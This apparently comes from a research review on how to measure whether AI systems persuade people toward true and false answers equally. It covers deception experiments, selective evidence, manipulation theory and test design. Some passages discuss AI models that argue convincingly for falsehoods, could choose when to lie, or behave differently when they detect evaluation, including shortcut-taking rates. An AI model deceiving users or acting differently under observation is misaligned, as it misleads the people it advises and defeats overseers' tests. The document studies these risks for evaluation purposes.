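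| Headline and explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Shift toward the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline, honest ("true") | 53% | 84% | 31 points |
| False headline, honest ("false") | 63% | 79% | 17 points |
| True headline, deceptive ("false") | 53% | 42% | 11 points |
| False headline, deceptive ("true") | 63% | 26% | 37 points |

Honest and deceptive explanations both moved people about 24 points on average. Whether the AI called the headline true or false mattered far more than whether the AI was right. People were more willing to start believing a headline than to stop, perhaps because they were sceptical at first and had more room to move towards belief. As a share of how far people could move, honest explanations moved them further for both verdicts (roughly 66 against 59 per cent when the AI called the headline true, and 45 against 21 when it called it false).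 The title's claim of equal persuasion therefore depends on the same choice of baseline as the Covid-19 results.

A larger experiment seemed to show that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested 1,192 people on headlines or trivia, again with explanations by GPT-3. People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and deceptive explanations changed their ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The final version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports only the headline half, with 589 participants, and keeps the same conclusion.

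The result of this comparison is open to doubt, partly because the researchers had not planned it. They also measured how far each rating moved in either direction, so a reader whose rating moved away from an explanation's claim counted as persuaded by it. In addition, people who start closer to the truth have more room to move away from it.

The way the researchers selected the explanations may matter even more. They discarded some until honest and deceptive explanations were logically valid about equally often. An explanation counts as valid if its stated reason would establish the verdict if it were true. This selection was sensible for studying the effect of logic, and people did believe false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. But if there tend to be more valid arguments for true answers, balancing the two sets removes part of the truth's advantage before the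 experiment begins.

This experiment also had a bare-answer control, in which the AI only called the headline true or false. Wrong labels alone made people believe false headlines more and true ones less. As in the reasoning experiments, a deceptive explanation was more persuasive than the bare answer, strengthening these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. Knowledge again helped little, and people who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

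### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure persuasion. When they compare average shifts, true and false answers are nearly equally persuasive for headlines, Covid-19 claims and the quiz by Liu and colleagues. When they compare the share of people won over among those who could have been, true answers are more persuasive in all three. Jones and colleagues made the model disagree with the judge in every final conversation, so their success rates are of the second kind, and any apparent conflict with a study of average shifts is partly due to the different measures.

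The conspiracy studies mostly avoid this problem because participants' belief started near the middle of the scale. They found no truth advantage unless the researchers told the model to be accurate. That fits the reasoning experiments, where the truth had almost no advantage among unsure people. Costello and colleagues chose participants who had not made up their minds, which left out the people whose knowledge would have helped them most.

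Confidence doesn't explain everything, however. In the Covid-19 consultancies, judges who started out wrong were more likely to change their answer than judges who started out right, by 13 percentage points at low confidence, 11 at moderate and 15 at high. The gap grew much more steeply with confidence on the reasoning problems, although the Covid-19 figures include consultants who agreed with the judge. The subject may explain the difference. Someone who is sure of the answer to a reasoning problem can work it out again while the model argues. But confidence about an antibody study probably rests on what the person has read, and the model can cite other sources.

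The studies also differ in how certain the true answers are. People can prove or look up the answers to the reasoning problems. For conspiracy theories, the researchers treated the case against each theory as the true side, while acknowledging that some conspiracies are real. The most common topic in their first study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which has plenty of real oddities for a persuader to cite. If a few of the theories are partly right, the comparison will understate the truth advantage, just as mislabelled hidden-passage questions do.

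Participants' expectations of the AI also varied between studies. Jones and colleagues warned theirs that the advisor might be wrong, whereas participants in the headline experiments thought they were getting help from a fact-checker and learned about the deception only at the end. Such trust tends to shrink the measured truth advantage. The label "AI" probably mattered little, since people in the 2022 headline study were about equally accurate whether they thought the explanations came from an AI or a human fact-checker.

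Incentives may matter too. Liu and colleagues offered bonuses to the most accurate judges, while Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers and think this may be partly why their models were so persuasive. Someone with money at stake might check an argument more carefully, which should reduce persuasion toward false answers more than toward true ones, or might defer to whoever seems to know more. None of these studies varied only the stakes, so they can't show which happens.

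## What equal persuasion shows about manipulation, and what it does not

In the first study by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o talked people into conspiracy theories about as well as it talked them out of them. It is tempting to call such a system manipulative. Spelled out, the argument for doing so is:

1. Between the two halves of the experiment, only the truth of the assigned answer varies.
2. On the whole, better reasons support true answers than false ones.
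3. A belief that responds to those reasons would therefore move further toward true answers.
4. The judges' beliefs move equally far toward both.
5. So their beliefs aren't responding to those reasons.
6. So the persuader changed their minds by some other means, which amounts to manipulation.

Most of this argument is about the judges. Only its last step is about wrongdoing by the persuader, and that step needs separate support, because people can ignore reasons when forming beliefs even if no one has manipulated them.

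### Reasons-responsiveness and tracking

The argument resembles two well-known ideas in philosophy. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Moderate responsiveness requires the person to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, unlike someone who would refuse a loan at 30 per cent interest but take it at 40. It also requires at least one situation in which the same mechanism would lead the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

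Equal persuasion doesn't prove that a judge's thinking fails this standard. The experimenter changes only whether the assigned answer is true or false, and the judge might respond to many other changes. For instance, she might drop the false answer if someone showed her a missing paragraph. Meeting the standard wouldn't rule out manipulation either. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be the person's own partly because a manipulator could implant one that responds to reasons.

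Robert Nozick's account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) is closer to the experiment. He argues that a person knows something only if her belief is true and tracks the truth. This means she wouldn't hold the belief if it were false, and she would still hold it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true. A high acceptance rate for false answers suggests that judges often fail the first tracking condition.

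However, Nozick's condition is about what the judge would believe if the story were different, while the experiment changes only which answer the persuader defends. It doesn't show whether a judge who thinks the captain had secret orders would still think so if he had simply lost his nerve. An experimenter could test this by writing a second version of the story, changing only the paragraphs that settle the question, and having the persuader argue for secret orders in both. That answer would be equally plausible at the outset in both versions, so its wording couldn't explain why judges accepted it more often in one than in the other.

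Even then, someone can fail to track the truth without being manipulated. A person who reads the time off a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is, even if the clock happens to be right, but nobody has manipulated her.

### Do the reasons favour the true answer?

Good experimental design can mostly ensure that only the truth of the answer varies, but showing that beliefs move equally far takes a large sample. In the final conversations of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 succeeded 76 per cent of the time with true answers and 82 per cent with false ones. With only 120 of these conversations, the success rate for true answers could have been anywhere from about 20 points lower to 9 points higher than the rate for false ones.

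The premise that better reasons support true answers is plausible for questions in general, but experimenters choose questions that people get wrong, or false answers that tempt careful readers. Better reasons for the true answers still exist, since somebody used them to settle these questions, but they may be hard to convey in a five-minute chat. For example, most people see at once why 0.999... looks smaller than 1, whereas the proof that they are equal takes several steps. Equal persuasion on such questions is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than equal persuasion on the questions people ordinarily ask.

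A more serious difficulty is that a judge can respond only to the reasons she is given. Suppose a story contains twelve lines that support the true answer and four that support the false one, and the persuader has room to quote three. Whichever answer it defends, it can show her three lines in favour and none against. If she takes them for a fair sample, she will end up equally confident in either answer, even though she weighed everything she saw correctly. The fault lies in how the evidence was selected, and nothing bypassed her reasoning. Most of the wrong verdicts in the hidden-passage consultancies involved missing evidence of this kind.

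A careful judge who understood the persuader's strategy would allow for the selection. If any persuader could have found three supporting lines, then finding them proves nothing, and she should stay at 50 per cent. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, covers models in which the target is rational in this sense and takes the speaker's strategy into account. But the judges in consultancy experiments know at most that the persuader may be defending a false answer, and someone asking an ordinary chatbot for advice has less reason to suspect that it has left anything out.

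Selective evidence may still be manipulation. Moti Gorin counts influence as manipulative when it deliberately fails to track reasons, so on his view a persuader that leaves out the decisive paragraph is clearly manipulating its listener, even if the listener reasons flawlessly. But we don't usually call it manipulation when lawyers select evidence, because everyone in court expects it and the other side gets to reply. So it matters what the persuader led its listener to expect. A system that presents itself as a neutral adviser and then argues for one side is harder to excuse than one that discloses which side it is on.

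### When deferring is reasonable

A judge may also accept an answer because she thinks the adviser is usually right. That is a reason to accept it, but it applies equally to any answer the adviser gives. The table shows how much deference can be justified by comparing three judges. The first goes by the arguments alone and accepts 84 per cent of true answers and 16 per cent of false ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 2 with no lean toward accepting or rejecting. The second accepts everything. The third judges arguments as well as the first, but also makes the best possible use of the knowledge that her adviser is right 95 per cent of the time.

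| How the judge decides | Accepts true / false answers | Truth advantage | Accuracy if the adviser is right half the time | Accuracy if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% / 100% | 0 points | 50% | 95% |
| By the arguments alone | 84% / 16% | 68 points | 84% | 84% |
| By the arguments and the adviser's reliability | 99% / 68% | 31 points | 66% | 96% |

With a reliable adviser, the judge with the largest truth advantage does worst. The best policy accepts about two thirds of the false answers because false answers are rare. If an experimenter then assigns the adviser false answers half the time without telling the judge, the same policy makes her look gullible.

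People seem to give AI systems credit for past accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 persuaded 96 per cent of participants to accept a false final answer after it had been right four times in a row, and 71 per cent after it had been right half the time, though each group had fewer than 25 people. In the fourth experiment, across true and false answers, GPT-5 won 90 per cent of final conversations after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. Human persuaders with the same records won 51 and 45 per cent. A perfect record helped GPT-5 more than it helped people, which suggests that judges were not simply following the record. They may have thought that a few right answers are better evidence of a machine's reliability than of a person's.

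Equal persuasion can therefore result from reasonable deference, without any manipulation. But judges who defer have little protection if a system that has earned their trust starts giving false answers, either because its training went wrong or because its operator changed its instructions. The comparison gives some idea of how many of those false answers they would accept.

### A rational judge who convicts the innocent

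Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can mislead even a judge who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result. The judge would acquit everyone if the investigation revealed nothing, and would convict 30 defendants in every 100 if it always revealed the truth.

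He does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

30/(30 + 30) = ½

so convicting is as good as acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. (He could make sure of it by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.) She convicts 60 defendants in every 100, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

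If "guilty" is the assigned answer, W_T is 30/30 (100 per cent) and W_F is 30/70 (43 per cent). A high acceptance rate for falsehoods therefore doesn't show that a judge has stopped reasoning. The judge in this example still has a truth advantage of 57 points, which might seem to support the idea that only a judge who isn't responding to reasons would have no truth advantage.

But that support depends on the judge's starting point. She convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she can't convict more innocent people than guilty ones. If a share p of defendants is guilty, p is at most one half, and she convicts all the guilty, her truth advantage must be at least

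1 − p/(1 − p)

The truth advantage is 57 points when p is 30 per cent, 18 points when it is 45 per cent and zero when it is 50 per cent. Experimenters try to start their judges near even odds, where a perfectly rational judge who has to pick an answer may show no truth advantage. Asking judges for probabilities helps, because a judge who was undecided and went along with the persuader would still report 50 per cent, whereas one who had come to believe the persuader would report more.

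The example also shows that a truth advantage may help the judge very little. She is right about all 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, or 70 out of 100, but she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor's evidence leads her to convict twice as many people as she would after a perfect investigation, without improving her accuracy.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the persuader in their model as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action". But if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the prosecutor is not manipulating the judge, because nothing is hidden from her. A real persuader has more freedom than this prosecutor, who cannot suppress or distort a result once he has it. An AI consultant, for example, can read the whole story and then leave out whatever hurts its case.

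### From the judge's failure to the persuader's fault

If an experimenter has ruled out selective evidence and reasonable deference, and the judge still accepts true and false answers equally often, the judge's belief probably isn't responding to the reasons for the answer. This doesn't show that the persuader manipulated her, because the cause may lie in the judge. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had a much larger truth advantage with human judges than with model judges. If a small truth advantage were proof of manipulation, the same system would be manipulative with the model judges but not with the human ones.

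Persuasion can be manipulative even if it works only on some people, as when a swindler fools only those who are confused. But we blame the swindler because he exploits their confusion. A low truth advantage means that an AI persuades almost as well toward false answers as toward true ones, which doesn't show that it is exploiting anything. An experimenter could test for exploitation by giving the AI information about its judge. If it switches from evidence to flattery when it learns that the judge is easily flattered, the case for calling it manipulative is much stronger than if it makes the same argument to everyone.

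Some philosophers would also want evidence of intent, and a sincerely mistaken adviser does not intend to mislead. People who supervise AI systems may not care much about this distinction, because a system that makes its errors as convincing as its right answers is a poor adviser whether or not it is manipulating anyone.

### Why a truth advantage doesn't clear a system

A large truth advantage also does not show that a system persuades people honestly. The system may be bad at defending falsehoods, as GPT-4 was in 2023, or the judges may already know many of the answers, as they did in the quiz by Liu and colleagues.

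Judges may accept a true answer for bad reasons. Jones and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a human advisor used mistaken reasoning to persuade a participant of the right answer. In the comparison, this counts as a success for the truth. Flattery can also lead judges to accept true answers. Suppose judges would accept 70 per cent of true answers and 30 per cent of false ones on the arguments alone, and flattery wins over half of the judges who would otherwise have rejected an answer. The rates rise to 85 and 65 per cent. True answers still have a 20-point advantage, although the flattery had nothing to do with the truth and more than doubled the acceptance of false answers.

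A system might also be honest about almost everything and manipulative about a few topics. A shop's AI assistant could give sound advice on a thousand products and mislead customers about the one with the highest profit margin, and its average truth advantage would barely change. The test therefore has to include the questions on which someone has a motive to mislead.

The comparison covers only beliefs about the assigned answer. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversation hadn't mentioned, rose after promotion and fell after debunking. Two conversations can change belief in the assigned answer equally but leave people with different attitudes toward what the AI says next.

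### Reading the truth advantage and the lean together

The table lists the four combinations of truth advantage and lean toward the persuader for a balanced experiment with two answers. It also lists the tests most likely to distinguish between the explanations.

| Truth advantage | Lean | What it supports | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | Judges tell true answers from false ones without trusting the persuader too readily. They may know the answers already, or the persuader may lie badly. | Ask judges the questions with no persuader. Use a persuader that defends falsehoods well. |
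| Large | High | Judges resist some false answers but accept many others. Flattery or trust may be adding to the effect of the reasons. | Give only the bare answer. Remove flattery and confident wording but keep the evidence. |
| Small | High | Judges accept most of what the persuader defends. Rhetoric, selective evidence and deference could all explain it. | Give only the bare answer. Plant flaws in the arguments. Show judges the omitted evidence. |
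| Small | Low | The persuader may have no effect, or may move some judges toward its answer and others away. There is little sign of manipulation. | Compare each judge's belief before and after. Check that someone with full information can answer the questions. |

GPT-4 with student judges fits the first row. The prosecutor fits the second row, with a truth advantage of 57 points and a lean of 21 points. GPT-4-Turbo with model judges fits the third, and a judge who decides by tossing a coin fits the last.

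The most suspicious pattern, a small truth advantage with a high lean, also has the most possible explanations. The simplest way to start narrowing them down is to remove the argument. If a bare answer is as persuasive as a full conversation, judges are deferring to the source. Jones and colleagues found that bare answers were far less persuasive, so deference to a bare recommendation can't fully explain the persuasion in their study.

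To plant a flaw, an experimenter writes a second version of an argument with the same length and tone but an error at the decisive step, such as a quotation that doesn't support the claim or a sum that doesn't add up. Half of the judges read each version. If 80 per cent accept the sound version and 50 per cent accept the flawed one, the quality of the argument matters a good deal. If 80 per cent accept both, the judges probably aren't checking the argument. The experimenter should first test whether other people from the same pool can find the error when asked to look for one, because even attentive judges would miss a flaw that nobody can see.

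Showing judges the omitted evidence tests whether the persuader misled them by leaving it out. If a judge abandons the false answer after reading the missing paragraph, her reasoning was working but the persuader had withheld evidence she needed. If she keeps the false answer, something else is the cause, perhaps the persuader's rhetoric or her own reluctance to change her mind again.

### From averages to actual conversations

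We can infer little about a single conversation from an average, even a well-understood one. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, the average rise in belief was 13.7 points. One participant, though, went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after GPT-4o argued for the theory, and wrote that people needed to "stand up".

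The results also varied by topic. For theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the model lowered belief by 26 points when arguing against them and raised it by 19 when arguing for them. For theories about rigged US elections, it lowered belief by 6 points and raised it by 14. These groups had 43 and 56 people, too few to establish that the topics differ, but enough to show that persuasion can be equal on average without being equal on every topic.

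Experimenters assign falsehoods at random, but a system that set out to mislead people could choose when to lie. Suppose judges accept 10 per cent of false answers on half of the questions and 70 per cent on the other half. The overall acceptance rate in an experiment would be 40 per cent, but a system that could identify the second half and lied only on those questions would succeed 70 per cent of the time. Experimenters can test for this ability by asking the persuader beforehand how likely it is to succeed on each question. Khan and colleagues add that the models they tested had received training that favours honesty, and that it is unclear how well their debate results would apply to deceptive models.

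A model may also behave differently because it notices the test. The UK's AI Security Institute examines leading models before their release. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's researchers also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

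A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that the change can be large. Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, was given a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment didn't test persuasion, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

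A persuader told to defend an assigned answer will often realise that it is in an experiment, and sometimes its instructions include this fact. It may not argue the same way with a real user. The truth advantage would look too large if the model behaves better under observation and so defends falsehoods less forcefully, or too small if it treats the exercise as harmless and lies more freely than it otherwise would. Running the comparison with and without a sentence that announces the test would help estimate the size of this effect, though not for a model that suspects a test either way.

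### Questions with no answer key

The comparison needs true and false answers that everyone accepts, and many of the subjects on which people fear manipulation don't have them. For example, an experimenter can't label either answer to whether a country should ban boxing as true. A system that argues equally well for both sides of such a question may just be a capable advocate.

An experimenter can test persuasion on forecasts by assigning the persuader one of two outcomes at random, recording the judges' verdicts and sorting the answers into true and false once the outcome is known. But the better-supported forecast is sometimes wrong. If every event has a 70 per cent favourite, a judge who always sides with the favourite will accept 70 per cent of the answers that turn out true and 30 per cent of those that turn out false. No judge could do better on the information available, so the truth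 advantage can't exceed 40 points. With 60 per cent favourites, the limit is 20. A small truth advantage for forecasts may therefore mean only that the events were hard to predict.

An experimenter can pay to settle some factual questions that nobody has answered yet. She might collect a thousand questions that people want to ask a system, draw 50 at random, and have specialists spend weeks on each. The truth advantage on those 50 is a fair but imprecise estimate for the whole thousand. She should draw them before knowing which are easy to settle, because a system may behave differently on questions that people can check. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can establish the correct answer even when no judge could follow the argument.

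An experimenter can plant a flaw in an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is right, for example by replacing a real statistic with an invented one in an argument for banning boxing. If people find both versions equally convincing, they aren't checking the statistic. This comparison tests whether their beliefs respond to the quality of the reasons, which is what the truth advantage was supposed to indicate, though it doesn't measure the truth advantage itself.

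The results of the hidden-passage experiments may not generalize to questions on which an AI system reasons better than anyone who could check it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their stories were short compared with, say, the published literature on a scientific question. They also point out that a stronger model may rely on knowledge from its training that it can't easily cite and a judge can't easily verify.

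When the judge can see the whole problem, selective evidence also becomes a less likely explanation for equal persuasion, and deference becomes a more likely one. Deference is often more reasonable in this case too, because a judge who can't follow a proof has little to go on except the reliability of whoever vouches for it. Showing her more evidence doesn't help, since she already has all of it. A second system that points to the faulty step might help if she can understand the objection.
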